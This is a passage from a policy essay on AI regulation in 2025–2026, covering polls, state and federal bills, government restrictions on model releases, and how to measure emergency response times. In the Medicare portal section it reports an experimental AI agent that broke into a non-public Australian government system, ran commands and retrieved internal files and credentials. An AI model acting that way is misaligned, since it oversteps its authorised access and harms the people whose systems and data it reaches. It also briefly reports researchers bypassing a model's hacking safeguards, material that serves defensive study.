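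Others on the right were making similar arguments that month. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute called releases of the newest models "national security events" (Mahmood 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for secure AI, had told the New York Times in February that politics was moving toward his position mostly because capabilities were increasing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. As an advocate, he has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports his account. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and he signed his own order on early access to models within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

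Beliefs about capabilities may therefore explain why a person or government changes position, even if they don't explain who opposes a given bill. Some conservatives also accept transparency duties without being alarmed about capabilities. A commentator for FAI, a right-leaning technology think tank, described SB 53 as not very harmful and "in many ways good" in *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025). The writer also complained that a fight between "accelerationists" and "safetyists" was distracting both sides.

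### What people tell pollsters

Majorities usually favour AI rules in polls, but many polls cover rules in general, not the measures in a no-regret package. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, as did about eight in ten Republicans. The question mentioned slower development, but respondents didn't have to say who should bear the burden or which government should make the rules.

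The Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys allow a rough comparison between people who are more and less worried about AI. Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Nearly six in ten of the public said not far enough, as did a slightly smaller majority of the experts, even though far more of the experts (56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of the public) expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years. However, being optimistic about AI isn't the same as doubting its capabilities.

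Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. About 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had. At least half put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent or less. Not everyone answered both questions, but if the people who answered each were alike, at least 20 per cent of researchers must have held both views (70 plus 50, minus 100). Some people who consider catastrophe unlikely therefore want one of the five measures, though someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction is not a complete skeptic.

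Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed several hundred American local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Local officials don't vote on federal bills, and party is only a rough guide to how much someone trusts government.

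The public administration scholar Justin Bullock and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted government more or saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This supports the part of the hypothesis about trust in government, but suggests that worry matters more among the public than it seems to among politicians. However, the questions were about restrictions, and someone who sees no great danger might oppose a ban on advanced AI but still want the government to test the software it buys.

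The polls from the 2026 midterms are too broad to show whether skeptics of AI danger support these measures. One exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but that total would include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction. To measure skeptics' support, pollsters would need to ask the same people how soon they expect dangerous AI, how competent they think government is, and whether they support voluntary, state and federal versions of each measure.

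### Sorting the decisions

| Kind of measure | Decision | Who opposed it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal capacity | Action Plan adopted, 2025; CAISI and NAIRR bills cleared committee, 2026 | Nobody voted no in committee | – |
| Voluntary federal testing | June 2026 order, with access cut from 90 days to about 30 | Trump, until officials revised it; reportedly Sacks and others in industry | America's lead over China |
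| Voluntary controls by companies | White House Accord, September 2026 | None of the six signatories | – |
| State duties on developers | Utah's HB 286 died without a final vote, 2026 | The White House | Conflict with its AI agenda |
| States' power to regulate AI | Senate kept it 99–1, 2025 | Tillis; Cruz before the final vote | A patchwork of state rules |
| Federal duties that override state ones | FRONTIER Act, no floor vote by early December 2026 | State officials who object to the override | States must be able to respond to new risks |

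The decisions mostly fit the hypothesis. Measures to build government capacity passed easily, voluntary measures passed once they were short or undemanding, and the White House fought hardest against a state-level duty. The opponents never argued mainly that AI was too weak to be dangerous. But the public record contains only the reasons politicians chose to give, and it is easier for them to cite America's lead over China than to admit that their donors dislike a measure.

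People who doubt only AI's capabilities are mostly missing from the table, because Narayanan and Kapoor have no vote and the prominent opponents tend to have several doubts at once. Sacks, for example, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had proved wrong, but he also dislikes state regulation, so we can't tell from his opposition which belief mattered more.

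The effect of a legal duty is also hard to separate from the effect of state action, because HB 286 involved both. Other cases help a little. By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI. These laws put no duties on developers and never became a national fight. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would impose federal duties. Its author, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers count 11 co-sponsors from both parties. So some Republicans will accept duties on developers when those duties are federal and replace the states' rules.

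Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill, which would let stricter state laws stand, may show how much the last condition matters. But it also requires companies to report more, so if Obernolte refuses to support it, it won't be clear whether he objects to the added reporting or to letting stricter state laws stand.

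## Whether capacity becomes a foothold for heavier control

The officials who fought state disclosure laws accepted federal testing and technical hiring with little resistance. Some regulation skeptics would have been warier. The foothold objection is that a government that builds the means to watch AI companies is more likely to end up controlling them, even if AI stays harmless. This can be reason enough to reject a measure even when heavier control is unlikely to follow. In the earlier worked example, a 0.4 per cent chance of heavier control was enough.

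### The case against the first step

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out much of this argument in 2023 in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Senators had just discussed licensing powerful models through a new agency. Thierer and Chilson replied that the United States had never had a regulator for a general-purpose technology such as software. Because every industry uses AI, they argued, an agency with power over all its uses would become "a shadow legislator". They also expected the leading companies to help write the agency's first rules and to benefit when those rules raised their rivals' costs.

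Thierer and Chilson predicted that Congress would find a new agency too contentious and begin with transparency rules, perhaps backed by audits. They thought audits could become a form of control. Developers may update a system every week or even every day, and they would have to wait if each audit needed a formal sign-off. Opponents of AI could then use each sign-off to try to block progress. Thierer and Chilson would rather rely on existing agencies, several of which can already recall unsafe products.

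The argument also applies to a no-regret package. Transparency laws define and list the companies that a licensing office would cover, and a testing office supplies the test and the staff. Legislators who would never have voted to create this capacity for licensing might approve each part because it seemed cheap and harmless. After a frightening incident, they would need only a short amendment forbidding the release of any model that hadn't passed the test. Repealing the amendment could be much harder than passing it. Even Winter and Bullock, who want the package, write that regulatory systems are stickier than people might expect.

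### How one step makes the next likelier

In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope", a 2003 Harvard Law Review article, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked when people should oppose a decision they like because it makes one they dislike more likely. He distinguished several ways the first decision can lead to the second.

Building government capacity can make heavier control cheaper to add later. In one of Volokh's examples, a city puts up street cameras but doesn't keep the recordings. Once the cameras are in place, keeping the recordings or adding face recognition costs little. Government testing of AI models could work the same way. Suppose 40 per cent of legislators want licensing whatever it costs, and another 15 per cent want it only if it is cheap. Once a testing office exists, licensing is cheap, so support rises from 40 to 55 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

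A law can also change attitudes, because people who have no time to study a subject may assume that an existing law rests on a sound principle. For example, a law that requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to go to an emergency office could lead people to put AI in the same category as chemical plants and dams. Reports of real dangers may change minds too, but skeptics have less reason to object to that, because the public would have learned something.

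Some laws create groups that gain from further laws. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A larger evaluation industry would have a financial reason to support compulsory testing and the expertise to argue for it. Its members might sincerely believe in compulsory testing, but there would still be more people lobbying for it. Laws can also have the opposite effect, since companies that have to file reports gain a reason to lobby for weaker duties.

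Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a fourth mechanism, which Volokh discussed as the need for enforcement. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that as release restrictions failed, governments would have to restrict open models, online access to closed models and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of release restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. This mechanism applies much less to capacity. If a capable open model spreads, a release ban has failed, but a testing office can still tell defenders what the model can do.

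### The reply about hammers

Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given new powers might see problems that aren't there. They can't promise that nobody will abuse a new power, but they think it short-sighted to prevent bad regulation by leaving regulators unable to do their jobs. They rely on elected bodies to supervise agencies, and they argue that collecting information, testing models and hiring experts are not the sort of powers that invite abuse. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse. They also expect a well-informed government to need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency.

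The last argument is their best, because it means capacity could reduce the chance of unneeded control. But the supervisors they name for the United States are Congress and the White House, and White House supervision doesn't protect against more control when the White House itself wants it.

They also describe compulsory audits as "the next step" after transparency and reporting, and openly defend the idea, arguing that well-designed audits would burden companies very little. To Thierer, this would look like an announcement of the progression he warned about. In the same essay, they urge people who want much stricter rules to support the package and keep campaigning for the stricter ones. That is sensible advice for building a coalition, but skeptics of regulation can see from it that some of their partners would regard the package as a beginning.

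### From SB 1047 to mandatory audits

At first sight, the state laws fit the objection that government capacity leads to heavier control. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Illinois's SB 315 then used California's definition of a reportable incident and added mandatory audits.

But SB 1047, the earlier and heavier proposal, had already included outside audits. SB 53 became law without them, so the idea of compulsory audits did not come from SB 53. SB 53 did give Illinois some definitions to copy, which a governor had signed into law and companies had begun to apply. This is a small example of a first law making the next one easier to draft.

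The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 probably didn't prompt the Illinois bill, because Arnold and Llerena were already comparing its text with California's that month. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April could have influenced the bill. The dates alone aren't enough to tell whether California's SB 53 or Mythos Preview mattered more.

Legislators introduced California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so neither bill can be a consequence of it. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given developers that chose certification some protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball has proposed a similar system so that less of the work falls to government. Winter and Bullock point out that such systems still need a competent public office to license the private certifiers.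 A regulation skeptic who prefers private certification therefore has a reason to support some government capacity.

AB 1405 is a better example of a possible foothold than SB 53. It would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct. It placed no duty on developers, but a register of auditors isn't much use unless somebody has to hire them. The bill would have made a later audit requirement cheaper to run and created a recognised profession that stood to gain from one.

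In California, Newsom's review of state law and the proposed shutdown power came only after the Hugging Face attack, although SB 53 had been law for more than nine months by then. The attack best explains the timing, but SB 53 would make the new power easier to write, because the state already defines the companies the power would cover and has an office that receives their reports.

Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in 2026, and Utah's HB 286 failed although it would have required little more than California's law does. These cases are too few to estimate the probability of licensing, but they show that legislatures can reject new controls and weaken existing ones.

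### Federal interventions in 2026

The federal record should worry regulation skeptics more, because within a few months in 2026 the government went from testing models to influencing who could use them.

Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that its hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. They had no specific legal power to make the request binding, but Anthropic had reason to avoid further damage to its relations with the administration, which had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

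Government testing seems to have mattered little to this request. Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself, and UK AISI had published its own results. The government's interest as a customer was part of the motive.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order on voluntary review of models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Some people in industry had wanted officials to have 14 days with a model instead of 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted. In this case existing capacity helped make the policy possible, because a government can't review a model without people who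 know how to test it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while a small number of trusted organisations received Mythos 5 for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

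Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

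Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor. Officials also had some reason to be cautious, since anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have had a model as capable as Mythos 5. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the government took a product away from its users because of abilities those users could get elsewhere.

US officials and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before the release, and Anthropic says no tester had found a way to defeat them broadly, but this didn't prevent the directive. During the suspension, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).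 Official testing therefore neither caused the suspension nor stopped officials from imposing it, though it may have helped persuade them to lift the controls.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department removed the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, help from its staff, and a large allocation of computing power. In this case control led to more capacity, the reverse of what the foothold objection predicts. A skeptic could reply that the new access will make the next intervention easier.

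That next intervention came before the first had ended. On 26 June, Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The company publicly confirmed the limit and complied, but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July.

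This is the federal case that best fits the foothold objection. In less than four weeks, officials went from announcing a voluntary review to deciding who could use a model. The order may have made OpenAI more willing to agree by making government involvement before a release seem normal. But the Mythos request came before the order, and Gold reports that the framework for the reviews still didn't exist when officials approached OpenAI. A source also told her that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos. The models' hacking abilities therefore explain both requests better than the voluntary review does.

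These interventions illustrate the costs that regulation skeptics have in mind. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball says that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up 15 per cent of it. Ball also doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved companies. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that supports AI safety rules, also objected to the approach, telling Gold that it was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

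None of the interventions depended on a new power from the no-regret package. The two White House requests had no legal force, and the Commerce Department's export powers rest mainly on a 2018 law. If CAISI had been refused funding, officials would have had the same power to restrict Anthropic but fewer people to advise them on whether restrictions were needed. The June events therefore weaken the foothold objection to a testing office, although they support the skeptics' wider distrust of how governments use power.

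### The fear that mild rules will replace strong ones

Some critics have the opposite worry. *Against AI Half Measures*, an essay by legal scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues that mild measures may leave people unprotected while giving the impression that lawmakers have done enough. It discusses transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics codes, and giving individuals more control over their data. The scholars consider these measures worthwhile and call many transparency bills sound policy, but they object to lawmakers stopping there.

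Hartzog and colleagues draw on the history of privacy law, in which companies turned audits and assessments into box-ticking that left their business models intact. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can act on the information, or if the people it exposes don't mind being exposed. Better technology may not help either, since an employer could use an unbiased monitoring system to control its staff, and might find it more attractive than a biased one. Hartzog and colleagues want duties of loyalty and care towards the people AI systems affect, outright bans on the most dangerous uses, and a right for individuals to sue.

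Recent state laws don't show this happening. California's transparency law didn't satisfy legislators in Illinois, who added audits, or California's own officials after the Hugging Face attack. But a federal transparency law could displace stronger rules if it also stopped the states from passing their own. Winter and Bullock think such an override would be hard to reverse, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023). American climate policy in the "no regrets" years is another reason for concern.

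Both fears could come true for different kinds of AI. SB 53 might lead to heavier control of frontier models and still do nothing for a tenant whom a landlord's scoring software wrongly rejects. An advocate can't honestly tell regulation skeptics that nothing more will follow the package while telling Hartzog's side that more will. It would be better to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's question openly, by stating which further steps the advocate would support, and on what evidence.

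### Safeguards and what they cost

A legislature can give a measure an expiry date, so that supporters have to win the argument again to renew it. The record is mixed. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, on business records, lapsed in 2020. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004. Expiry dates seem to work when a measure still has determined opponents, and to do little once officials rely on it.

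Expiry dates can also slow a government down. Good engineers are less likely to join an office that may close in two years, and those already there may leave early. A legislature could avoid this by putting the expiry date on companies' reporting duties and funding the testers permanently.

Narrow mandates limit what an office may do or how it may use information, but they can fail. The government created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings, and for decades printed on the cards that they were not for identification. Other agencies, banks and employers used the number to identify people anyway. A list of AI developers might spread to other uses just as easily unless the law forbids those uses. A narrow mandate also makes it harder to respond to surprises, as California's narrow definition of an incident did after the Hugging Face attack.

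Separating testing from enforcement seems to last better. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but after more than half a century it still can't write safety rules. NASA runs a reporting scheme for pilots and has likewise gained no power over them. The drawback is delay, because another body has to decide how to respond to each recommendation, and it may do nothing.

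The United States has only partly separated these roles for AI, since CAISI belongs to the same department that restricted Fable 5. A simple rule would require the department to get a written finding from CAISI before restricting a model. CAISI would have perhaps 48 hours, so that the check couldn't block an urgent response. In June, that might have been long enough to find out whether weaker models could do the same things.

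Lawmakers can also reserve new powers for themselves, which protects against officials who would gradually extend their own. This is the slowest safeguard, given how few laws Congress passes. A faster version would let officials act at once but end any restriction they impose after 30 days unless Congress approved it. It matters a great deal what happens when Congress does nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, by contrast, an emergency continues if the president renews it each year and Congress doesn't stop him. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 has lasted more than four decades.

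Courts offer some protection when these safeguards fail, but they are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and policy changes reversed the restrictions, but that took most of the 1990s. A restriction lasting a small fraction of that time could cover the whole period in which an AI company can profit from a model.

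Safeguards written into a law on CAISI would bind only CAISI, so they wouldn't have prevented the Fable 5 directive. Preventing another like it would mean limiting the Commerce Department's older powers, for example by requiring reasons, evidence and a deadline. Anthropic asks for something similar, a power to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It is also working with other companies to draft a scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. One criterion is how much a failure lets a user do that existing tools don't. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the flaw Amazon found would score low.

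Regulation skeptics may find this choice uncomfortable because a statute could make arbitrary interventions rarer, but it would also establish the power they wanted to prevent, which is government authority to decide which models a company can release. After June 2026, opposing the statute no longer means that officials will leave releases alone, because they have already restricted releases without one.

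## Measuring whether capacity shortens response times

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, which shows that a government can act quickly without a large testing office. But the restriction may have achieved little, so anyone measuring response times has to record what each action achieved as well as when it happened.

The argument for building capacity as insurance depends on the result of this measurement. If testers, reporting duties and technical staff don't help a government respond to an emergency sooner or better, paying for them as insurance brings no benefit even if an emergency happens.

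### Five stages

After an event, somebody has to notice it, tell the government, work out what happened, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Each of the usual measures can shorten only some of these stages.

| Stage | It ends when | Measures most likely to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Someone recognises that something has happened | Government testing, which tells defenders what to look for; research on detection |
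| Detection to notice | An official body receives a report | Incident reporting; the whistleblower protections that go with transparency duties |
| Notice to assessment | Officials know what happened and how serious it is | Technical hiring; government testing; published descriptions of how a system should behave |
| Assessment to decision | Someone with authority chooses an action | Technical hiring, if the experts have access to that person |
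| Decision to effect | The harm stops or a defence is in place | Research that has already produced usable tools |

The five measures help least with the fourth stage, which depends more on who has authority and on whether officials agreed beforehand what evidence would justify each response.

A measure that speeds up one stage of a response can't save more time than that stage takes. If officials spend five days on assessment at the end of a three-month delay, doubling the number of assessors will hardly change the total response time. The stages can also overlap, since officials can warn hospitals about a flaw before they finish investigating it.

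It is harder to decide when to start measuring response time for a new capability than for a breach. A model may be able to break into networks weeks before its developer announces that it can. A government that measures from the announcement will look faster than one that measures from the day the capability existed.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia is unusually well documented. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it then found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI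 found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, when the agent first got in, to 10 September, when OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. In Australia it was already 19 June, so with both dates in Australian time the gap is 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the rest of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

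| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Detection to notice | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Notice to assessment | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| Assessment to decision | 15 September | Less than a day |
| Decision to effect | 15 September, with the portal offline by 6 pm | Less than a day |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past activity after the Hugging Face breach. If someone on the team noticed it a few days earlier, detection took slightly less time than that date suggests, and reporting took slightly more.

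Suppose Australian law had required OpenAI to report within a fixed time of discovering the incident, and that OpenAI had obeyed:

| Reporting duty | Notice due | Days saved | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | – | – | 83 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |
| Immediate | 12 August | 29 | 54 |

A duty to report within 72 hours would have cut the delay by almost a third, and a 15-day duty by about a sixth. Detection took 54 days, 65 per cent of the total, and no reporting duty could have shortened it. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion within a day and then taken the same 29 days to report it, Australia would have known after 30 days, sooner than under any rule in the table.

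These savings assume that the clock starts on 12 August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". A rule like New York's starts the clock when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company could argue that the clock hadn't started until it finished validating. California's 15-day rule probably wouldn't have applied, since nobody was hurt.

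The extra weeks didn't make the notice fully accurate either. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Since the company had to correct its first version anyway, it could have sent a brief one sooner.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its staff for urgent review. Outsiders would need to test this claim, but if it is true, better monitoring by the developer would have saved more time than any official measure. Services Australia could also have noticed the intruder itself, as Hugging Face did within days in July, but it learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that national auditors had already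 rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". If an agency watched its own logs more closely, it would also be better protected against human hackers, so this is probably a no-regret policy, though most lists of AI policies don't include it.

Officials shut the portal less than six days after the email arrived, about 6 per cent of the time since the breach. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, but nobody dealt with it until Friday afternoon, 35 hours later, and staff only started validating the report on Monday. A contact point with someone on duty could have saved perhaps three or four days for very little money.

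Australia had also launched an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year. On 19 September, nine days after the email, a minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it hadn't, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. The institute therefore did nothing to speed up the first response. It might not have helped much with closing an ordinary software flaw, but nobody had a procedure that would have let it find out whether it could help.

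On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this sets no rule or start date. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The government hasn't settled the deadline, and this case suggests it should think at least as hard about detection.

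### Three governments and one model

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 allows a comparison between governments, because each faced the same news on the same day. In the table, that day is day 0.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official test | Results out on day 6 | Under way by about day 24 | Under way by day 156, on a later model |
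| Advice to defenders | Day 6 from UK AISI, day 8 from ministers | By June, with allied governments; possibly earlier | No clear date |
| First government decision | Day 8: ministers write to businesses | About day 23: White House asks Anthropic not to widen access | May: Commission says it will secure access from August if needed |
| Capacity beforehand | Cyber tests since 2023; a large testing institute; a national cyber agency | A small CAISI; large intelligence and cyber agencies | The AI Office, unable to enforce its powers until day 117; a cyber agency, ENISA |

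MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) dates the British results to 13 April. UK AISI calls the testing "pre-deployment", so it may well have begun before the announcement. UK AISI had been building harder cyber tests since 2023 and could run them on the new model without designing new ones. Two days later, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that UK AISI had found the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate and sign up for free government warnings of attacks.

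The American dates are less certain. Transformer relayed a report that National Security Agency staff were testing the model by around the end of April, but they could have started weeks earlier. Cyber Daily reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, jointly advised organisations to patch faster, disconnect systems that needn't be exposed and rehearse their response to a breach. American agencies may have issued some advice of their own before then.

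The EU had the longest wait. In April Germany's cyber agency was talking to Anthropic but couldn't test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the Commission had spent weeks trying to get access. Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, about 53 days after announcing the model (first reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). ENISA's testing became public only on 10 September, in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then the model was Mythos 5, and ENISA still didn't have the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

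Two thirds of the European delay therefore came after the company had agreed to give access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to settle terms and the EU had to create a secure way to use the model. A secure facility ready in April might have saved some of those 103 days, but it wouldn't have saved all of them, because in June the American government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5.

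The rows of the table don't measure quite the same thing. The British figure is for published results, while the other two are for tests that had reportedly begun. A letter to businesses and a request to restrict a model are also very different decisions. The White House was arguably slower than British ministers, but its action more directly affected who could use the model.

### Why the comparison can't show cause

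The government with the most testing capacity published results first, as advocates would predict, but Anthropic chose who could test Mythos Preview. It may have chosen UK AISI because the institute was good at the work, in which case capacity did speed up the response. It may also have preferred a friendly government with no power to fine it. Comparing three governments can't separate these explanations, because the governments also differ in law, language, size and closeness to American companies.

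ENISA's experience with another model suggests that the developer matters a great deal. It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, but had waited five months for Anthropic's model. ENISA can't have grown enough over the summer for that alone to explain the difference. However, the Commission's enforcement powers had come into effect on 2 August, and by September ENISA had probably worked out how to handle such a model securely. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate hacking abilities in-house, but the office's evaluators would still need access to the model.

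*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, gave general advice to business leaders and network defenders on 23 April, day 16. The agency isn't known to have tested Mythos Preview. A government can evidently warn people about a model within about two weeks by reading the developer's announcement and repeating standard security advice. Testing may have let Britain respond a week sooner than New Zealand, and it let ministers say they had checked the company's claims.

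### Better designs

An exercise with a control group would show most clearly whether capacity shortens response times. Organisers could give teams of officials the same simulated incident and let a randomly chosen half of the teams consult model testers and a register of earlier incidents. The organisers would then record how long each team took to reach a decision that independent judges considered sound.

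Such a trial is affordable but needs more teams than one might guess. Suppose teams without the extra help take ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of four, and the help saves three hours. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × 4² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 3² ≈ 28 teams

The trial would need 56 teams, or 280 people if each has five members. It would need fewer if every team worked through two different incidents, one with the help and one without, in random order. People behave differently when they know an incident is invented, so the hours saved in a trial might not match those saved in a real emergency.

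An unannounced drill avoids part of that problem. A government could send a realistic warning, like the one OpenAI sent to Services Australia, to 40 of its agencies on a Friday night. If 20 of them, chosen at random, had already been given a new AI contact point, the difference between the two groups in how long a qualified person took to reply would be good evidence of the contact point's effect. The drill would test only one stage of the response, but it would require little more than the officials' time.

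Researchers could use real incidents to compare response times before and after a policy takes effect. For example, they could compare how long companies take to notify officials in the years before and after New York's 72-hour rule begins in January 2027. But better detection can make average delays look worse. When OpenAI searched its old records in August, it found incidents from June, each already about two months old. A government that counted only known incidents would have seen its average detection time rise because of that search. The average also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which have the longest delays. To correct for this, researchers could group incidents by the month they happened and update the figures for past months as more are found.

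Series also need plenty of cases. With three or four serious incidents a year, one slow company can double the average.

Where there is only one case, researchers can use process tracing, which means following it step by step and looking for evidence that each step led to the next. In Britain, ministers cited UK AISI's tests and its estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months, so the tests probably influenced when they wrote and how urgently. But they also told businesses to take the same steps as for traditional threats, so they could have written the advice without any test. Drafts of the letter would help show whether the tests made it earlier. If officials began it on 7 April and added the results a week later, the tests made it more persuasive but not earlier. Emails like the ones the Australian government released would be enough to find out.

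### What other fields have measured

Public health has the most developed target for response times, called 7-1-7. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed it in The Lancet in 2021. Under 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify public health authorities within one day, and complete a set of early response actions within another seven days. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory and informing the public.

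Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection met the target in 54 per cent of events, notification in 71 per cent and early response in 49 per cent. Only 11 events (27 per cent) met all three parts. Measuring each stage separately helps a health ministry decide whether to put more money into clinics, telephone lines or response teams. But the study relied on past records and had no comparison group, so it can't show that adopting the target sped up detection, notification or response.

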